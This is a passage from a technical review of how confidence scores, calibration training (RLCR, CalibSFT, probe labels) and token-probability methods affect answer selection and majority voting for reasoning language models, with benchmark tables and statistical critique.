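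Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers Qwen3-8B gave on MATH-500 from 522 to 339. This is weaker evidence because a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer distinct answers even if its errors are as scattered as before.

The other models partly confirm the pattern. Althoubi predicted in writing that reasoning models would have an index above 0.45 on MATH-500 and the others below it. All eight set-ups (the two Qwen3 models in both modes, plus the other four models) matched the prediction. But the groups overlap on the multiple-choice benchmarks. Gemma 3 27B had an index of 0.722 on GPQA Diamond, higher than either Olmo model, so the index depends on a model's family as well as its reasoning.

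Model size may matter too. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but that self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, don't become rarer with size. Size can't explain Althoubi's main result, because Althoubi compared each model with itself.

### What concentrated errors do to a vote

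With three right samples out of eight, the result of a vote depends on how many of the five wrong ones agree. If the wrong answers are 27, 27, 49, 3 and 12, the right answer wins by three votes to two. If they are 27, 27, 27, 27 and 49, it loses by four votes to three. Weighting the votes by confidence can still make the right answer win, but only if right samples weigh more than 4/3 as much as wrong ones on average. If all five wrong samples agree, the ratio has to exceed 5/3.

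On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about the same share of Qwen3-8B's errors with reasoning on (31%) as with it off (32%). Accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points with reasoning on (from 94.8% to 96.4%), compared with 5.0 points with it off (from 84.4% to 89.4%), because there were fewer errors to correct. On the other four benchmarks together, voting removed a larger share of errors in the four reasoning set-ups (16%) than in the four without reasoning (9%).

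The concentration of errors does little harm overall because reasoning leaves fewer problems where it can affect the vote. When most samples are right, the right answer wins no matter how the errors are distributed. Althoubi calls problems with at most three right samples out of eight the danger zone. The table shows their share of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
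|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 11.4% | 3.4% | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 79.8% | 17.0% | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 30.5% | 6.0% | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 47.0% | 33.9% | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.4% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 11.4% |

On average, the danger zone is 2.7 times smaller with reasoning on, or 2.0 times smaller if AIME is excluded. On the multiple-choice benchmarks it is only 1.4 to 1.6 times smaller, so repeated errors remain a bigger concern there.

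The danger zone also includes problems with no right sample, which no vote can solve. Among problems with one to three right samples, the plain vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time in the reasoning set-ups and 14.4% of the time in the others. A difference in this direction would be expected if concentrated errors hurt voting, but it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.10), and Althoubi doesn't claim it as confirmation.

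### When no sample is right

A weighted vote can only choose an answer that some sample contains. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured how often this limit applies. They gave 150 recent competition problems to three reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model) and took 16 samples per problem. The plain vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples in only 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%). Even perfect confidence scores could have raised accuracy by only 9.3 points, and realistic ones would achieve part of that.

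Drawing more samples from the same model didn't help much either. Ma and Zhang generated eight further traces and replaced the original answer only if at least five of them agreed on a different one. This rarely happened, and it never happened when they required seven or eight to agree. When the original vote was wrong, the new traces most often failed to agree on any answer. That fits the low collision index on AIME, where two wrong answers matched only 19% to 26% of the time even with reasoning on. On hard problems with open answers, voting may fail more because the model rarely produces the right answer than because it repeats the same wrong one.

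Methods that generate new answers can get past this limit. Ma and Zhang had the models write programs to solve the problems, and changed a vote only when at least six of eight agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 votes per hundred and turned no right answers wrong. The prefix-consistency vote of Iwase and colleagues can also pick an answer that appears only in a rewritten ending.

### Hard science questions

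Voting can lower a model's accuracy on most problems while raising its average accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports this for two small instruction-tuned models on GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems but raised the average from 34.2% to 36.9%. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the problems but raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3%.

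For example, if 30% of samples on a question are right and 50% give the same wrong answer, a vote over 64 samples is almost never right, so voting lowers accuracy by nearly 30 points. If 40% are right and each wrong option gets 20%, voting raises accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%. Voting lowers accuracy on more questions than it improves, but the gains are larger. In the real data, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

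The study tested a rule meant to use large votes only where they help. The rule drew eight samples and accepted their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. It saved samples but was no more accurate than voting over 64 every time. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness on these questions. For Llama-3-8B, the most common answer was right on 28.6% of the problems with the most agreement and on 30.4% of those with the least.

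Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain this failure. That may be right, but reasoning can't have caused the concentration here, because neither model reasons at length. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B still had at most three right samples on a third of the GPQA Diamond problems, so reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty either.

### Weighted voting in 280 combinations

Althoubi then tested whether confidence scores could improve the vote. The twelve scores, all computed from the model's own output, fall into six groups:

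- probes, which include a last-token probe and the model's verification of its own answer
- entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible
- log-probability of the answer or the trace
- length of the trace
- agreement among the eight samples
- number or density of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait".

Six methods each weighted votes by one score, taken from a different group, and a seventh combined those six scores using weights fitted on MATH-500. Testing the seven methods with eight model set-ups on five benchmarks gives the 280 combinations. None beat plain majority voting after correction for multiple comparisons. Even before correction, only five reached the usual 5% significance level, fewer than expected by chance.

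Weighting votes by confidence changed only 1,010 of 65,576 decisions. The weighted vote was right in about 569 of these and the plain vote in at most 441, a net gain in accuracy of roughly 0.2 percentage points over all decisions.

If the 1,010 decisions were independent, chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split. But the seven methods reweighted the same samples, and all the models answered the same problems, so a few problems may account for many of the wins. The pooled result is therefore consistent with a small real gain but doesn't establish one.

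The average gain was 0.6 points on AIME and 0.15 on MATH-500. Althoubi takes this as a sign that the apparent effect shrinks as the number of problems grows. Another explanation is that there were more votes to correct on AIME, since its danger zone was several times larger in every Qwen3 set-up.

### How much this counts against CISC

The test did not reproduce CISC. The score closest to P(True) was the model's verification of its own answer, which was in the same group as the last-token probe. The test used only one score per group to weight votes, and Althoubi's tables label the one from this group "probe", so the verification score probably never weighted a vote. Weighting by agreement can't change the winner, so 40 of the 280 combinations could not have shown a gain.

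Althoubi doesn't cite CISC or describe a softmax with a tuned temperature. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that raw P(True) scores improved accuracy by 0.8% at ten samples, compared with 1.1% after tuning, so the missing softmax matters less for P(True). It could matter more for the other scores, whose scales differ widely.

The tests were also too small to detect a gain of CISC's size. A gain of 1% is about five problems on MATH-500 and less than one on AIME or AMC. If weighting corrected five votes and spoiled none, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06, which isn't significant even before correcting for multiple tests. With 280 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00018, which requires at least 14 changed votes, all of them improvements. The average combination had 3.6 changed votes.

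Suppose instead that weighting turns 2% of votes from wrong to right and 1% from right to wrong. A single test, uncorrected for multiple comparisons, would need about 2,400 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Taubenfeld and colleagues had about 17,000 questions.

Half of the set-ups in the comparison didn't reason at length, and weighting produced no significant gain on those either. CISC had worked on earlier Gemma and Qwen models of the same general kind. The lack of significant gains therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes weighted voting fail. The scores and the small number of problems are at least as likely to explain it.

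The study is better evidence that easy benchmarks leave little room for improvement. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's plain vote got only 18 of the 500 MATH problems wrong. If the right answer is among the samples in 43% of such cases, as Ma and Zhang found on harder problems, weighting could correct about eight votes. A gain of one percentage point would require correcting five of those eight without making any correct votes wrong. That would be hard even with a good confidence score, and a user would gain little by trying.

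A direct test would compare P(True)-weighted votes from one model with reasoning on and off, with $T$ tuned on separate questions and enough hard problems to detect a small gain. Part of this needs no new computation, because Althoubi's supplementary records contain all twelve scores for every sample, including the verification score, so anyone can rerun the vote with a tuned softmax.

### A score that changes direction

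The fitted combination of six scores gives each score a coefficient, which is positive if a higher score counts in favour of an answer. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient of the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. Turning reasoning on therefore made a higher log-probability count against an answer instead of in its favour, although the model's weights were the same.

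Althoubi claims this reversal only for the 8-billion-parameter model. For Qwen3-32B, the coefficient was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on. It was also negative in both Olmo models and positive in both Gemma models.

These coefficients are weaker evidence than they look. Each one measures what a score adds to the other five. If agreement and log-probability tend to rise together, log-probability can have a negative coefficient even if right answers have higher log-probability. The fit also has no margins of error, and with reasoning on, only about 4% of Qwen3-8B's answers on MATH-500 were wrong. But in tests by Iwase and colleagues, Ministral 14B's token-probability scores also tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

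Althoubi's explanation is that the probability of the answer reflects how firmly the trace has already settled on it, not how likely it is to be right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* gives a similar explanation for models that write much shorter chains of thought. It measured the margin between the log-probabilities of the chosen option and the best alternative. Even when a Qwen2.5-7B sample disagreed with the most common answer to its question, the model was practically certain of the option its reasoning had led to, with a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one.

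The first version of that paper concluded that confidence on these problems does not indicate correctness. A later version withdrew that conclusion because the margin does contain some information across questions. The margin exceeded 10 in 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Between right and wrong answers to the same question, the average difference was −1.4 points (−5.0 to 2.2), so the margin did not detectably help in choosing among them. The paper credits Taubenfeld and colleagues with the distinction between comparing across questions and comparing answers to the same question.

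Some scores, including agreement, were related to correctness in the same direction with reasoning on and off. Agreement was the strongest single score in both modes, although reasoning seems to make it slightly less informative across questions. For Qwen3-8B, its AUROC fell from 0.952 with reasoning off to 0.918 with it on for MATH-500, and from 0.869 to 0.805 for the other four benchmarks together. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, but the two modes were hard to tell apart on individual benchmarks.

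The number of hedging words also seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The AUROC fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the part of the count that trace length could predict. The count mostly reflected trace length, since longer traces contain more hedges and harder problems tend to produce longer traces.

A reversed score is worse for voting than a useless one, because it gives extra weight to wrong answers. CISC's softmax can't correct this, since a higher score gets a higher weight at any positive $T$. Tuning $T$ can at best restore the plain vote, and only if the score is also reversed on the tuning questions, which it may not be. In Olmo 3 Think 32B, the score based on answer-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.389 on MATH-500 but 0.803 on AIME, although both are competition mathematics.

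## Training the score or replacing it

When a prompted score fails on a reasoning model, the easiest remedy is to rescale it, which needs only the model's text and some labelled questions. Isotonic regression, for example, replaces each stated score with the model's accuracy on labelled questions where it gave about that score, and never reverses the order of two scores. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* tests this on Qwen3-14B, using TriviaQA to fit the correction. Calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.013 on new TriviaQA questions, but only from 0.542 to 0.274 on three other sets of factual questions, because the correction reflected the model's accuracy on TriviaQA and the other questions were harder.

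Telling right answers from wrong ones more reliably requires a different score. A user who has the model's weights can train the model to state better scores, or fit a classifier that predicts whether an answer is right. If only token probabilities are available, the user can compute a score from them.

### A reward for honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward and call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

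$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer stated with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 0.9 confidence and −0.01 with 0.1.

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 0.5 or 0.9 earns 0.45 and stating 1 earns 0.40.

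The model could also avoid the Brier penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The table shows the expected reward for honest confidence under three rules.

| Reward | Certainly wrong answer | 20% likely to be right | 70% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | 0 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 0 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

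With the Brier penalty alone, the deliberate error earns the highest reward. Adding the correctness term fixes this, because the expected reward for honest confidence becomes $p^2$, which rises with $p$. The logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. Even with the correctness term, a deliberate error therefore earns more than an honest attempt with a 20% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that adding the correctness term works for any proper scoring rule with a bounded penalty, if the term has enough weight.

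The reward weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 20% adds 0.04 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 100% adds 0.36. With the ordinary reward, each improvement adds 0.2. But accuracy barely fell in the experiments.

### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong and a confidence between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained the same model with the ordinary reward and fine-tuned a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether its answers were right.

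| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward must have stated almost 100% confidence in nearly every answer, because its calibration error equals its error rate. Its prompt asked for a confidence score straight after the answer. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty before giving the score lowered the calibration error only to 0.34, so most of RLCR's advantage comes from the training.

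In mathematics, the separate classifier did better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR also reached 0.78 when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. But this model's accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without that fine-tuning.

These models wrote only about 250 to 300 tokens per question. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar reward to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and allowed much longer traces. The model had to restate the problem, list the facts, write a plan, reason, answer, assess its work and give a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward had four equal parts, for correctness, structure, references to the earlier sections and confidence. The correctness and confidence parts add up to RLCR's reward plus a constant, with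 a further penalty if the model leaves out the score.

Sun and colleagues gave their comparison models the same amount of training but rewarded only correct answers. When a prompt asked these models for a self-assessment and a score, they often gave no score.

| Comparison model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 6% | 11% | 30% | 45% |
| 4B | 6% | 50% | 70% | 98% |
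| 8B | 5% | 29% | 60% | 92% |

The models trained to give a score did so in at least 99.4% of cases on every benchmark. Scores were rarest on AIME, where a warning would be most useful. But the low rates may be specific to these models and this prompt. The untrained Qwen3-14B in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* gave a readable score in 72% to 98% of its traces, depending on the set of factual questions.

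For the 8-billion-parameter model, training raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71 on MATH-500 and from 0.48 to 0.68 on GSM8K. On GPQA Diamond, the comparison model had a higher AUROC (0.72 versus 0.68), but only on the 29% of traces that had a score. The AIME comparison is meaningless because the untrained scores come from only one or two traces per run.

The GSM8K baseline also looks faulty. Its calibration error was 0.708, and a model that solves nearly all of these grade-school problems can't be that overconfident, so either it stated very low confidence on easy problems or the program misread its scores. The trained model's error of 0.043 doesn't depend on this baseline.

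### Why the training can stall

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B before any such training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly got high scores. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, it still used only a few values per question. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC didn't rise.

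They explain this with the gradient, which determines how strongly training changes each score's probability. If the model states score $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient for that score's logit (the raw value that goes into the softmax) is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating that score and $J$ is the average over all scores. A rarely used score has a small $\pi_i$, so training barely strengthens it even if it is exactly right.

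Suppose a model's answers are right 30% of the time, and it states a confidence of 0.95 in 98% of cases and 0.3 in the rest. Counting only the Brier penalty, the average reward is −0.63 for stating 0.95 and −0.21 for stating 0.3. Yet the gradient for 0.3 is only 0.008, because the model rarely states it. If the model stated each score half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about 13 times larger. With 32 responses per question, as Damani and colleagues used, 52% of questions would produce no response with the lower score.

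*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes a failure that fits this account. In the longest of several runs with an RLCR-style reward, Qwen3-14B's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had only lightly tuned these runs.

However, a model that habitually gives high scores can sometimes still learn. RLCR worked for Damani and colleagues even though their starting model was also very overconfident, with a mean confidence of about 93% and an accuracy of 40% on HotpotQA. That model may have used a wider range of scores, or the missing paragraphs may have given it more obvious reasons for doubt.

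Wang and colleagues propose a supervised training stage before reinforcement learning, called CalibSFT. For each question they sample 50 responses, calculate the share $s$ that are right, and replace the confidence in each response with the target

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c$$

If 20 of the 50 are right, $s$ is 0.4, so the right responses get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The targets average 0.4, which is the correct confidence for the question, and right responses still get higher targets than wrong ones.

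The model answers many questions correctly either every time or never, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers draw equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model trains on the whole scale. It learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. Sun and colleagues had earlier made a similar but simpler change, moving some of the scores in their training examples into the lower part of the scale before reinforcement learning.

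The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, with mathematics as the only training subject.

| Training | Mathematics AUROC | Mathematics ECE | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

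RLCR alone improves AUROC in mathematics by about 0.10 over the untrained model, so the training works even though the habit of stating high scores limits it. Adding CalibSFT helped with all five reward methods that Wang and colleagues tried. It didn't lower average accuracy, but stated confidence outside mathematics was still off by 18 points on average.

AUROC in mathematics also depended on the confidence scale. With CalibSFT and RLCR, it was 0.796 when the model chose between "low", "medium" and "high", and 0.863 when the model could state probabilities in steps of 0.01.

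### Training on what hidden states indicate

A model's hidden states (the activations it computes for each token) can contain information about correctness that its stated score lacks. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trained a probe, a linear classifier, on Qwen3-14B's hidden state at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. The training data were right and wrong answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions.

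On new TriviaQA questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.948 and a calibration error of 0.015, compared with 0.825 and 0.178 for the stated score. It also worked on EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions, where its calibration error was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for the stated score. On very hard questions from SimpleQA, its calibration error was still fairly low at 0.075, but its AUROC was only 0.705.

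A probe works only where a program can read hidden states, so the researchers trained a model to state the probe's scores itself:

1. Sample 20 responses to each training question and score them with the probe.
2. Replace the confidence numbers in each response with the probe's score, including any numbers within the reasoning.
3. Use another model to keep only responses whose wording fits the new number.
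4. Fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of these responses.

One example question is which British city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow, but the model answered York with a stated confidence of 85. The probe scored that answer at 0.665, so the training example replaces 85 with 66 and keeps the model's remark that it isn't completely sure.

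After training, the stated score had an AUROC of 0.928 and a calibration error of 0.024 on TriviaQA. Across the other three datasets, AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783 and calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113, which is less than half the error left after isotonic regression.

Labels based on how often the model answered each question correctly were worse for training, with a calibration error of 0.227 on the other sets, even though with ten samples they estimate the model's true accuracy better than the probe does. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to state what its hidden states already contain, but can only memorise the rest for each training question. Nearly all of the probe's advantage came from questions that the model never answered correctly, where training on the probe's ranking of the responses made the model state lower confidence.

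The method doesn't catch wrong answers that the model gives consistently and with high confidence. In a multiple-choice test that presented each question's options in four orders, Qwen3-14B sometimes chose the same wrong answer every time. The original model's mean confidence in these cases was 0.89, the probe's 0.67 and the trained model's 0.69. Training therefore lowered the confidence scores, but on average they still rated these wrong answers as more likely right than wrong.

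### Better scores, nearly the same votes

The researchers then used the trained Qwen3-14B's scores to choose among 16 answers to each TriviaQA question.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 74.69% |
| Single most confident answer | 77.75% |
| Plain majority vote | 78.59% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 79.05% |
| Perfect selector | 87.19% |

Weighting votes by confidence gained 0.46 points over the plain vote, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.0, so the true gain could be zero. A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever there is one among the 16, would have gained 8.6 points, and weighting achieved about 5% of that. Picking the single most confident answer did worse than the plain vote.

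So a large improvement in the scores barely improved the votes. The scores had become much better at showing which questions the model can answer, which doesn't help a vote among answers to the same question. The probe's AUROC on answers to the same question was 0.650, hardly better than the 0.637 for how often each answer occurred. The original stated score reached 0.596.

The training labels show the same difference. One version of the method gives every response to a question the same label, the average of the probe's scores for that question. This version had the lowest calibration error outside TriviaQA, at 0.099, even though its labels contain nothing that could help a vote choose between responses to the same question.

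Damani and colleagues had more success with RLCR. Weighting votes by confidence made their HotpotQA-trained model more accurate than plain voting, on average over seven datasets. RLCR rewards the model for scoring right answers higher than wrong answers to the same question, so it could in principle improve voting more than training on labels that are the same for every answer to a question. But the model's reasoning was short, so the result doesn't show that models that reason at length would gain as much. Measuring within-question AUROC before and after training would show whether a given training method helps with voting.

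Sampling several traces still makes the trained scores more useful for deciding when to abstain. On TriviaQA, averaging the stated confidence of eight traces that agreed on an answer lowered the Brier score from 0.0886 to 0.0755.

### Scores from token probabilities

Self-certainty, from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* by Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

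$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_{ij}\bigr)$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. With only two possible tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. The calculation requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which a provider's short list of top tokens doesn't contain. To vote, Kang and colleagues rank the samples by self-certainty and give higher-ranked ones more votes. They report that accuracy keeps improving as the number of samples grows.

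DeepConf, introduced by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Think with Confidence*, needs only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{ij}$$

$C_i$ is high when one token dominates, because the other tokens then have very low probabilities. DeepConf averages $C_i$ over stretches of the trace and scores the trace by its lowest-confidence stretches or by its end (the "tail" version), since an average over the whole trace can hide a short low-confidence passage. It then discards the lowest-scoring traces and weights the remaining votes. It can also stop a low-confidence trace early to save tokens.

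On AIME 2025, the DeepConf paper claims 99.9% accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B with 512 traces, compared with 97.0% for a plain vote. It also claims that stopping early saves up to 84.7% of tokens. The accuracy gain is less than one problem out of 30, so the token savings are the more important claim.

PiCSAR, proposed by Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), adds the log-probability of the reasoning $r$ to that of the answer $a$ given the reasoning, for a question $x$:

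$$\log P(r \mid x) + \log P(a \mid x, r)$$

The method returns the answer with the highest sum. The paper reports gains of up to 10.18 points on MATH-500 and 9.81 on AIME 2025. The first term depends heavily on the length of the reasoning. At an average log-probability of −0.2 per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning contribute −200 and 1,200 tokens contribute −240, while the answer's term is often close to zero. Without a correction for length, the sum will tend to favour short traces.

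Independent tests only partly support these methods, and DeepConf's claim doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. In the comparison by Iwase and colleagues, DeepConf came first only on two benchmarks with GPT-OSS-120B, the model used for its headline result. Both DeepConf and self-certainty failed on Ministral 14B.

No test here used PiCSAR's exact sum, but several used something close to one of its parts. In Damani and colleagues' voting test, the average probability of the generated text was a worse weight than trained confidence. Althoubi's weighted votes, some of which used log-probabilities and entropy, showed no significant gain. The probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.64 for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and 0.57 for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral reasoning model, below the stated score in both cases. Damani and colleagues found 0.72 on HotpotQA but only 0.52 in mathematics.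 These AUROCs compare answers across questions, so PiCSAR may still help to choose among answers to one question.

### Choosing by access, samples and purpose

The table gives a starting point for each situation. "Test" means measuring AUROC on labelled questions with the exact model and prompt to be used, pooled across questions for abstaining and within each question for voting. A voting score passes if its within-question AUROC is above 0.5 and the weighted vote beats the plain one.

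| Access | Samples | To abstain or route | To vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1 | Stated score, with a cut-off set on labelled questions | Not possible |
| Text only | 2 to 8 | Average of stated score and agreement | Plain vote, with the stated score to break ties if it passes the test |
| Text only | More than 8 | The same average, though further samples add little | Plain vote |
| Log-probabilities | 1 | Stated score, or P(True) if it does better in the test | Not possible |
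| Log-probabilities | 2 or more | Average of stated score and agreement | Test P(True) and DeepConf as weights, otherwise plain vote |
| Weights | 1 | A probe if the program can read hidden states, otherwise training with probe labels or with CalibSFT and RLCR | Not possible |
| Weights | 2 or more | Trained score, averaged over samples that agree | Test prefix consistency first, then P(True) and DeepConf, otherwise plain vote |

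Training is worthwhile mainly for abstaining and routing when a system will answer many questions of a similar kind. The evidence for probe labels comes from factual questions, and the evidence for CalibSFT with RLCR is strongest in mathematics. For a few hundred questions, drawing a second sample is much simpler and needs no access to the weights.
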